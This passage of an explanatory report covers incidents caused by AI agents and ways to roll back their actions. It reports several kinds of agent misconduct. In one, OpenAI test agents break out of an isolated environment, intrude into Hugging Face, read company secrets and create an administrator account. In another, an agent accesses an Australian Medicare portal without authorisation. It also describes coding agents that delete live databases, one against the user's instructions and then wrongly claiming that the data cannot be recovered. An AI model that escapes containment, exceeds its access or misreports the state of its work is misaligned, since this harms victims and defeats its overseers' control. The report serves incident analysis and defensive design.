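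Automation reduces total exposure much more. Qualys measures exposure by multiplying the number of affected machines by the days each remains unrepaired. In this example, it falls 95%, from 10,000 machine-days to about 510. This is a large gain if each machine is a separate risk, but the time until the last repair still matters most if a single unrepaired machine can reinfect the others.

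## Timelines of incidents caused by AI agents

When an agent damages another organisation's systems, either side may detect it first. The victim may notice an intrusion without knowing whose agent caused it, and the operator (whoever runs the agent) may see strange behaviour but not realise that it has harmed anyone outside. In two 2026 incidents, both caused by agents that OpenAI was training or testing, the victim and the operator detected the problem days apart in one case and about a month apart in the other. Incidents in which a coding agent deletes its own user's data are simpler, because the user is both operator and victim.

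### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents exploited a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages and reached the internet. They then searched Hugging Face, a public host for AI models and datasets, for material that would help them solve their test tasks.

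According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The table combines OpenAI's times with those from Hugging Face's disclosure and later forensic account.

| Time (UTC) | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
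| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI | Staff open a security incident after the package server fails |
| 7 July | OpenAI | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Outside OpenAI | First action in Hugging Face's forensic account |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face | A server gives the agents internal secrets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Hugging Face | An agent runs its first command on a server |
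| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face | Last action in the forensic account |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | Staff detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | An alert reports unusual activity on internal systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff connect their agents to the intrusion and tell Hugging Face |
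| 21 July | OpenAI | The company discloses its role |

The forensic account starts two days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's log, agents broke into a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud service, on the morning of 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack. The earliest actions were therefore probably preparation, so 04:38 on 11 July is a better starting point for the harm to Hugging Face.

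### When the victim noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that the incident was detected "earlier this week", so detection came about two to five days after the first leak. The recorded actions stop on Monday afternoon. This would fit containment that day, but the agents' test runs could also have ended on their own.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the compromise by connecting several of them. But the attack had run over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that no alert had reached a responder that quickly during the weekend.

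Responders first gave the attack logs to commercial language models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The reconstruction of the attack took hours, while Hugging Face would normally have expected it to take days.

By 16 July, staff had closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials known to be stolen. They had started replacing other credentials as a precaution but had not finished, and they were still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The repair mark therefore belongs some time after the disclosure.

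### When the operator noticed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognise the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server to post messages to other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

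The June alert came two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face, so it was a chance to prevent that harm rather than a detection of it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. Some employees had seen it by then, but the information had not reached the people who could act on it.

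The response on 5 July was much stronger but did not contain the agents for long. Staff took the package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and responders let the same kind of test resume. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through the server again, using a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the server's developer knew about.

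The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, took control of the machine running their test environment and created an administrator account. They also completed an assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

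The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source by comparing the evidence each had.

OpenAI's containment work then continued for more than a week. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

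### Where accounts of the intrusion differ

According to OpenAI's technical report, staff made the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July. Some accounts date the discovery to 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public announcement. On 26 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened, which is correct if the week is counted from the end of the recorded actions. Counted from the first leak, OpenAI's detection latency was about nine days.

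The sources also differ by a day on an earlier contact, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a concerned customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, gives the date as 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible three or four days later.

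### The rate of agent actions

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the forensic account, gives daily counts. The rates in the last column account for the incomplete first and last days.

| Day | Actions | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 |
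| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 |

The whole period lasted 6,466 minutes, so the average was:

17,613 ÷ 6,466 ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

About two thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Because agents keep working at full speed over the weekend, an organisation that responds more slowly on those days can miss most of an attack like this one.

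The average covers all the agents together, so any single agent may have been much slower. It is also a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that most of the actions failed. Every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. A few successful steps did most of the damage. Working credentials were on the agents' message board within 26 minutes of the first server exposing its secrets on 11 July.

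The failed actions still made the response harder, because investigators had to separate them from the successful ones. A person who spent 30 seconds on each recorded action would need about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them all. This helps explain why Hugging Face used a language model to do it.

### The Medicare portal and the delay in notification

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the break-in only in September, when OpenAI told it.

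Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. It places the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. That was the evening of 18 June in UTC, which is why other accounts give the earlier date.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
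| Access until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| Record until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Email until agency staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Seeing it until staff confirmed the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum. The two figures total 83 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 days, counting from 18 June.

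After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and found the incident. It waited about a month to tell the agencies because, according to Bot Mutiny, it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They saw it on a Friday afternoon, began testing the claim the following Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. That same day, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office and several other national bodies learned of the flaw nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI offered a briefing.

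Notification is easy to overlook in the five-mark timeline, which puts repair directly after detection. When the operator and the victim are different organisations, the operator can stop its agent but can't fix the victim's server. The victim can start only after it notices the harm itself or hears about it:

victim's detection latency = the shorter of (its own time to notice) and (operator's detection latency + notification delay)

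The notification delay here runs from the operator's detection until someone at the victim reads and understands the message. Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion within about five days, so OpenAI's message on 20 July did not shorten its detection latency, but it did identify who was responsible. Services Australia had not noticed anything after almost twelve weeks, so it could not respond until it was notified. If OpenAI had sent even a short warning on 12 August, the agency could have begun its checks about a month earlier.

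The consequences appear to have been limited. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. But the flaw remained in a government server all summer, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The delay mattered more because of that risk than because of the files the agent had read, since their disclosure could not be undone.

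Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access, which involved several government websites, and for its handling of the response. Albanese then described OpenAI as having been constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

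### Rules on reporting, and cases found later

Few rules set a deadline for this kind of notification. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But that report would have gone to a regulator, and a victim would have heard sooner only if the regulator had passed it on.

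The same article was about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the case but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met the deadline. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

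Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, before OpenAI had connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and begun the wider review. The list therefore grew in October mainly through a search of old records, and its growth doesn't show that incidents became more frequent that month.

### Databases deleted by coding agents

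Coding agents have also caused damage that was obvious to their users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 company executives.

Lemkin soon noticed the deletion, but the agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, so some early reports described the records as lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and confirmed that users could restore a whole project from the company's backups.

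In the second case, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the agent sent the company's hosting provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the database and the backups stored beside it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that this took nine seconds. The newest other copy he could find was three months old.

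Crane knew about the deletion almost immediately, but for more than a day he did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Rental companies had no record of bookings for customers who were arriving. He helped them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, which is slow and likely to leave gaps. Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Articles written before the recovery, which described the data as permanently lost, are out of date.

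In both cases, people misjudged whether the data could still be recovered because they lacked information about the backups. Lemkin relied on an agent that was wrong about the system it was using. Crane could see only the copies available to a customer, while Railway could reach others. A user without this information might give up on a recovery that is still possible, or start rebuilding in a way that overwrites the old data. The practical reversal window therefore depends partly on how quickly the user can reach someone who knows which copies exist. The provider's backup and deletion design determines whether there are any copies to recover.

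### The incidents compared

The table uses the same milestones for all four cases. For Hugging Face and Medicare, it lists detection by the victim and by the operator in separate rows.

| Mark | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 11 July 2026, first leak | 19 June 2026 | July 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
| Operator's detection | 9 days later | Up to 54 days later | Soon afterwards | Almost at once |
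| Notification delay | Less than a day | At least 30 days | None | None |
| Victim's detection | About 2 to 5 days after the leak | 84 to 88 days after the access | Same person as operator | Same person as operator |
| Repair | Unfinished on 16 July | Under way by 14 September | Rollback, once the user tried it | About 2 days after the deletion |
| Point of no return | At once for copied data | At once for files read | Not reached | Not reached |

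For Medicare, the notification delay includes the day and a half that the email waited. The victim's detection time is given as a range because staff needed four days to confirm OpenAI's claim.

The deletions were obvious because a missing database stops an application from working, so every user of the application becomes a watcher in the sense of the earlier model. The intrusions were not obvious, and the Medicare portal kept publishing its statistics as usual. Both deletions turned out to be reversible, but nobody could take back the data that the other agents had read.

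Recovery at PocketOS took far longer than detection, as it did with malicious packages. At Medicare, detection took longer than recovery. The two organisations took twelve weeks to send the email, but staff were already working on the repair four days after it arrived.

### Incidents missing from the record

Like the statistics on malicious packages, the public record of agent incidents leaves out undetected incidents. It also leaves out undisclosed ones. The problem is worst for recent incidents. Suppose that agents cause ten incidents a month, and that half are detected after one day and half after six months. A count of known cases after the first three months will include about 15 of the 30, all detected within a day. Once the other half have been detected, the average detection latency for all 30 will be about 90 days.

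In July 2026, the Medicare access would not have appeared in any list of agent incidents, and it might have stayed hidden much longer if the Hugging Face intrusion had not led OpenAI to search its records. Other companies may have similar cases in records that they have not searched or no longer keep. OpenAI's long list of disclosures is weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often than its competitors' agents, because a company that searches more thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents.

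Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be disclosed than others. Lemkin and Crane had large audiences or a strong reason to complain in public, and a missing database is easy to describe. When an agent changes a few hundred prices or addresses in a working database, nothing is visibly missing. The user may blame a colleague for the errors, or correct them one at a time without looking for a common cause. Such errors would be detected slowly, as in the Medicare case, and the original data would be permanently lost if the backups expired before anyone noticed.

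The cases are more useful as examples of what can happen than as a basis for averages. One incident shows that an operator can miss an agent's access to an outside system for weeks, and another shows that a single command can delete both a company's data and its nearest backups. Operators who assume neither can happen to them need a reason to think their monitoring or permissions are better than those in these cases.

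## How agent actions can be rolled back

The databases at Replit and PocketOS could be recovered because the hosting companies still had copies. An operator can prepare for mistakes like these in four main ways: copy the whole system, save an instruction that reverses each action, plan a compensating action for each step, or delay actions until they are safe to carry out.

An invented example shows how these designs differ. An online shop's agent handles an order in four steps:

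1. At 10:00 it reserves one unit of stock in the shop's database.
2. At 10:01 it charges the customer's card through a payment company.
3. At 10:02 it updates the customer's record in the shop's database.
4. At 10:03 it emails a confirmation to the customer.

At 10:10 the shop discovers that the agent ordered the wrong product. Steps 1 and 3 changed the shop's data, while steps 2 and 4 had effects outside the shop.

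### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a complete copy of a system at one moment. If the shop saved one just before 10:00, it can overwrite its database with that copy at 10:10, which releases the stock and restores the customer's old record. Restoring a snapshot doesn't require knowing exactly what the agent did, so it works even if the agent left no usable log.

Restoring the snapshot does not undo the charge or the email, because the snapshot does not include the payment company's systems or the customer's mailbox. It can make the charge harder to refund, because the shop's own record of the payment disappears. It also erases every other change made to the database since 10:00, including other customers' orders.

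### Running a stored inverse

An inverse is an action that exactly cancels another. Suppose an agent processes orders for a shop. Before each step, the shop saves the inverse and any information needed to run it, such as the customer's old address. If the order turns out to be wrong, the shop runs the inverses and leaves the rest of the database unchanged.

The inverse of an action has to preserve changes that other people have made since. Suppose a shop has ten units in stock, the agent reserves one, and other customers then reserve three, which leaves six. Restoring the saved number would set the stock to ten, even though three of those units are reserved for other customers. The inverse should instead add one unit to the current stock, which gives the correct count of seven.

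The charge and the email have no exact inverse. Even a full refund leaves two entries on the customer's statement.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build inverses into the tools that agents use. Each tool has a prepare part that saves whatever the inverse will need, an execute part that makes the change, and a reverse part that restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

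CoAgent is meant for several agents working on the same system at once. It ranks them at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. If the second agent's change arrives before the first agent's, CoAgent reverses it, applies the first agent's change and then reapplies the second agent's.

Some tools, such as those that make payments or send external email, cannot have a reverse part. CoAgent tags these as unrecoverable and does not run them until every agent with an earlier rank has committed, meaning that its work has become final. In the shop, the agent could reserve stock and update the record immediately, but the charge and the email would wait. This wait prevents conflicts between agents, but nobody checks the order during it. If the agent were working alone, it would have no earlier agents to wait for and could send the wrong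 email immediately.

CoAgent also deletes the saved information when the agent's session commits. If the shop discovered the mistake the next day, the inverses would no longer be available.

The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half in a simulated office and half on a small cluster running Kubernetes, a system for running programs across servers. In five of 100 trials, an agent misjudged a warning that its information was out of date. Agents without coordination produced a correct result in 13% of trials. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another.

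In a second test, agents using CoAgent solved 63 of 71 cloud-operation tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the list of available tools, which gave the agents better ideas about what to check, so the result is weak evidence of how well undo works. CoAgent also created 12 tools for changing the cluster, each with a working reverse script. The changes were real but affected only a test cluster on the researchers' own server.

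*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses undo to make trial and error safer in cloud operations. One agent tries to repair a fault, and the system then checks whether the alerts have stopped and the service is healthy. If the repair has not helped, an undo agent restores the service to its earlier state before the next attempt. According to miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, STRATUS also rejects unrecoverable actions, such as deleting a database, before they run.

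STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud and AI systems, notes that the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Cloud repair also suits the design unusually well because a quick check can show whether a repair worked, whereas an order for the wrong product triggers no alert.

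### Compensating in reverse order

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A saga divides the work into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed ones in reverse order.

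To use a saga, the shop needs a log of completed steps with details such as the payment reference. At 10:10 it would:

1. email a correction to the customer;
2. put the old record back;
3. refund the card;
4. release the stock.

The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the shop released the stock first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for an item that the shop no longer held.

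A saga can be rolled back partway. Suppose the product was right but the agent entered the wrong delivery address at 10:02. *Revisable by Design* proposes finding the earliest action that conflicts with the corrected instructions and returning to the point just before it. The shop should therefore keep the stock reservation and the charge, because undoing them would only add compensating actions and repeated work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, restarting the task wasted 14.6 times as many steps as following this rule, with results of similar quality.

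Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add a saga to existing agents. RAC records every tool call in a permanent log and looks up which tool compensates for which. Cancelling a flight, for example, compensates for booking one. Developers can list these pairs, or a language model can suggest them. When a call fails, RAC proceeds in this order:

1. It retries the call if the error seems temporary.
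2. It looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. It compensates for all the completed steps.
4. It tells the agent what happened, so the agent can decide what to do next.

In simulated customer-service tasks, RAC raised the success rate from 82% to 97% for an airline, from 90% to 100% for a shop and from 45% to 99% for a telephone company. A task also counted as a success if the agent handed the request to a person and left no unwanted changes.

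A harder test, using simulated bookings, required an agent to book flights for three people and then cancel the first two bookings when the third failed by design. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three with GPT-5.4, which the researchers chose for its stronger reasoning. Ordinary agents failed every time with both models. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that a better model does not guarantee a better rollback.

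If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is risky. Nothing reverses an email, so RAC could skip step 4 of the order and report a complete rollback, and nobody would send the customer a correction. Waghmare and Sufi's system has a safer default, which treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible.

### Holding effects back until commit

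With delayed commit, the shop saves the agent's intended actions in a queue and carries them out later. If the queue is due to run at 10:15, the shop can delete the wrong order at 10:10, before anybody outside sees it. Of the four designs, only this one can prevent the mistaken email. If the shop doesn't notice the mistake until 10:20, the actions have already taken effect and the shop needs one of the other designs.

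Some steps cannot easily be delayed. The agent cannot find out whether a card payment will succeed until it contacts the payment company, and another customer may take the last unit while the reservation is queued. miclchen points out that an agent may also treat a queued email as sent and write a follow-up that refers to it. The agent therefore needs to keep track of which of its actions are pending.

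*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delayed commit with compensation. Atomix delays changes that can wait, such as edits to local files. It lets other actions run immediately and compensates for them in reverse order if the task fails. Irreversible actions wait for explicit permission. In the shop example, the record update could wait, the stock reservation could run immediately and be compensated for if the task failed, and the email would need explicit permission.

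Atomix also controls the order in which agents commit. Each tool call has a number, *e*, and each resource, such as a file or customer record, has a "frontier" that shows how far earlier work on it has progressed. A group of changes can commit only if, for every resource *r* that it affects:

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*

If agents A and B are numbered 5 and 6 and both change the same record, B cannot commit until A finishes. If A hangs, B has to wait until something cancels A.

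The researchers tested Atomix on 30 tasks each from WebArena (web browsing), OSWorld (desktop programs) and τ-bench (customer service). They made 30% of tool calls fail on purpose. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Snapshots with retries | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation without retries | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
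| No protection | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement probably comes from retrying. With a 30% failure rate and no retries, a ten-step task has a 2.8% chance (0.7^10) of finishing without a fault. With three retries, a step fails only if all four attempts fail (0.3^4 = 0.81%), so the whole task has about a 92% chance of avoiding an unrecovered fault. Atomix did clearly better than snapshots only on τ-bench. Mohammadi and colleagues put real failure rates at 1% to 10%, well below the 30% in the test.

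A separate email test shows the value of delayed commit more directly. The researchers ran a two-email task 600 times with each method. With snapshots and retries, the agents sent 1,351 emails instead of 1,200. The 151 extra were duplicates, because restoring a snapshot did not unsend the first copy. Atomix released no email before its task had committed. A version of Atomix without the frontier rule did just as well, so the protection came from holding the emails rather than from ordering the agents.

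The main tests used real browsers and virtual machines, but the tasks took place in test environments. The email test was also a controlled simulation, so the results do not show how Atomix would work with real customers or payment companies.

The table shows what each design can do for the wrong order, assuming that the shop notices it before a delayed commit.

| Step | Snapshot | Stored inverse | Saga | Delayed commit |
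|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stock | Undone | Undone | Undone | Never happens |
| Charge card | Remains | Remains | Refunded, perhaps with a fee | Never happens |
| Update record | Undone, along with later changes | Undone | Undone | Never happens |
| Email customer | Remains | Remains | Followed by a correction | Never happens |

### The later-writer problem

Restoring an earlier state can erase work done after the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a price list at 10:00 and an employee adds a new product at 11:00. If the shop restores the 09:59 version at noon, it removes both the agent's error and the new product.

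Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to restore a text file after an agent has edited it. The first overwrites the whole file with the saved version. The second does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current version so that it can remove only the agent's changes.

They tried each method in four situations, with four versions of the file that differed in their characters and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. Each result in the table was the same for all four versions.

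| Situation | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |
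| No saved copy available | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit | Blocks the agent's edit |

Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work, but the agent's error remains until a person fixes it. The three-way merge repaired more cases automatically, although it also needed a person when both edits affected the same line. The experiment used small artificial files and made the edits one at a time, so it shows how the methods behave but not how often they would succeed in an office where people edit files simultaneously.

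Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git, which records successive versions of a project as "commits". A standard command can undo the latest commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented the error.

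In another Git test, the agent committed during a merge, while Git was combining two lines of work. The undo command restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. A person who looked only at the files would have thought the undo was complete.

SQLite, a small database program, produced an even more misleading result. The agent created a table, another user added a row, and the recovery procedure deleted the table along with the user's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have passed this as a perfect recovery.

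A more careful method worked for changes to existing rows. It saved the old value and restored it only if the row still contained the agent's value. This undid the agent's change without affecting later edits to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, the method left the newer value in place.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor. An operator who wants to rely on undo therefore has to test it in the programs the agent uses.

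### Why late detection makes restoration harder

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work a restoration puts at risk. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour, and an agent has wrongly altered 1,000 customer records. If staff or customers change each record about once every ten days, at random times, the chance that nobody has changed a particular record after *t* days is e^(−*t*/10).

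| Restoration after | Other orders a full snapshot would erase | Altered records that somebody has since changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 4 |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 95 |
| 30 days | 144,000 | 950 |

If the shop detected the problem after five minutes, it could restore the snapshot and ask about 17 customers to order again. After a day, restoring individual records would be better. An automatic tool could safely repair about 905 of them and leave the other 95 for a person, who would need about 16 hours at ten minutes each. After 30 days, a person might have to examine 950 records, which would take about 158 hours. Late detection therefore also increases remediation latency, even if every backup still exists.

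A three-way merge would reduce this work when the agent and the later user changed different parts of a record. People can keep changing the records until they are restored, so the shop may also need to block changes while it prepares the repair.

An agent's action is harder to roll back when other people or programs have made changes since. Deleting a database partly limits this problem, because an application that cannot run takes few new orders. If an agent instead changes a shop's prices, the shop keeps working and customers keep buying at the wrong price. Restoring the price list would not correct those sales.

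Other agents can copy a mistake, sometimes within seconds. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, one agent was assigned to repair services running a faulty version of a program. A second agent copied the faulty version into a new service about two seconds before the repair. The first agent finished its repairs and reported success, but the new service still had the fault. Restoring only what the original mistake affected would miss such copies.

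### Rollback that fails or repeats an action

Rollback can cause new harm if it also resets the agent's memory. For example, an operator saves an agent's state, and the agent then charges a customer's card and crashes. The agent restored from that save has no record of the charge, so it may charge the customer again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls an action like the first charge an unrecorded external effect.

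The paper describes a similar problem with access keys. An agent requests a key, rolls back to an earlier state and requests another. The first key may still work, but after the rollback the agent no longer has the identifier it needs to revoke it.

A common protection is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. If the payment company receives the same label twice, it recognises the second request as a repeat and does not charge the card again. This works only if the restored agent reuses the label. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), notes that a restored agent often writes a slightly different request, which the outside service then treats as new.

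The operator can keep an agent from repeating outside actions after a rollback by storing each action's label and result in a log that the rollback does not reset. After a restart, the agent reads the recorded result instead of acting again. The Atomix prototype keeps its labels only in memory, so a crash can erase them and allow duplicate actions.

Compensating actions can also fail. If each has a 95% chance of success and failures are independent, a rollback of three actions succeeds completely about 86% of the time, and a rollback of ten about 60%. Atomix tries a failed compensation up to three times and then logs it for a person to handle. RAC's published procedure stops at the first failed compensation and reports an error. In the shop, a failed refund would also leave the stock reserved, because the procedure would stop before the last step, which releases it.

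A recovery system can also take too many actions. Perera and colleagues tested SagaLLM, an earlier system that replans when something unexpected happens, on an impossible scheduling task. Without limits on time or computation, it went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. With real bookings, each action could have cost money or confused a customer. Limiting retries and compensating actions is a simple safeguard.

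*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. Its recovery package includes the earlier settings, the versions of the agent's tools and the steps to convert stored data back. Restoring only the old instructions may not work if the format of the agent's database has since changed.

### Backups within the agent's reach

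A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it, as happened at PocketOS. miclchen notes that agents often inherit all the permissions of the employee who set them up, because creating narrower permissions is tedious. Such an agent can delete any backup that the employee can.

The same risk applies to stored inverses, compensation logs and queues of pending actions. An agent that can edit the log could remove the payment reference needed for a refund. An agent with the password to the shop's email account could bypass the queue and send messages directly. The Atomix prototype doesn't manage credentials, so the operator would have to restrict the agent's access separately.

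The operator can give the agent a credential that lets it work on the live database but not delete or overwrite backups. A separate service creates the backups, and a different account restores them. Staff who control that account can still restore the old state, but the agent can no longer repair its mistakes alone. Finding a member of staff takes extra minutes, which is a reasonable delay in exchange for a backup that the agent cannot destroy.

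### How often outside effects can be undone

Few research systems offer rollback. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or about 6%. The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

Even these figures overstate how often agents can undo outside effects. The 27 works include systems that only restore the agent's stored memories and systems that compensate for unfinished tasks. Fewer still can reverse a completed outside action, such as a payment, but the survey does not count them separately. The survey also covers only a selection of research, so its percentages do not describe the agents that companies use.

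Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it took, after an agent's stored information was corrupted. The Atomix and RAC experiments do report success rates, but for faults that produced an error immediately or soon afterwards. *UndoBench* (2026), a newer set of 36 workflows and 36 faults, tests whether an agent that can complete a task can also recover when an outside system fails partway through. These tests are closer to a payment company immediately rejecting a shop's charge than to the shop discovering a month later that its agent has been charging the wrong customers.

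## How long the response window needs to be

An operator can work out in advance whether it could undo an agent's mistake in time by comparing its own estimated response time with the reversal window of each action the agent can take. If the response takes longer than the window, the operator can lengthen the window, respond faster, or limit how much damage the agent can do before somebody stops it.

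### Estimating the response time

A response has five stages. The first two make up detection latency and the other three make up remediation latency.

| Stage | What has to happen | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alert fires or a person sees something odd | Nobody looks at the affected data |
| Confirm | Someone recognises the action as harmful | The user might have asked for it |
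| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | That person is asleep or on holiday |
| Stop | Staff cut off the agent's access | The agent holds several credentials |
| Repair | Staff restore the data or compensate for the action | Other people have changed the data since |

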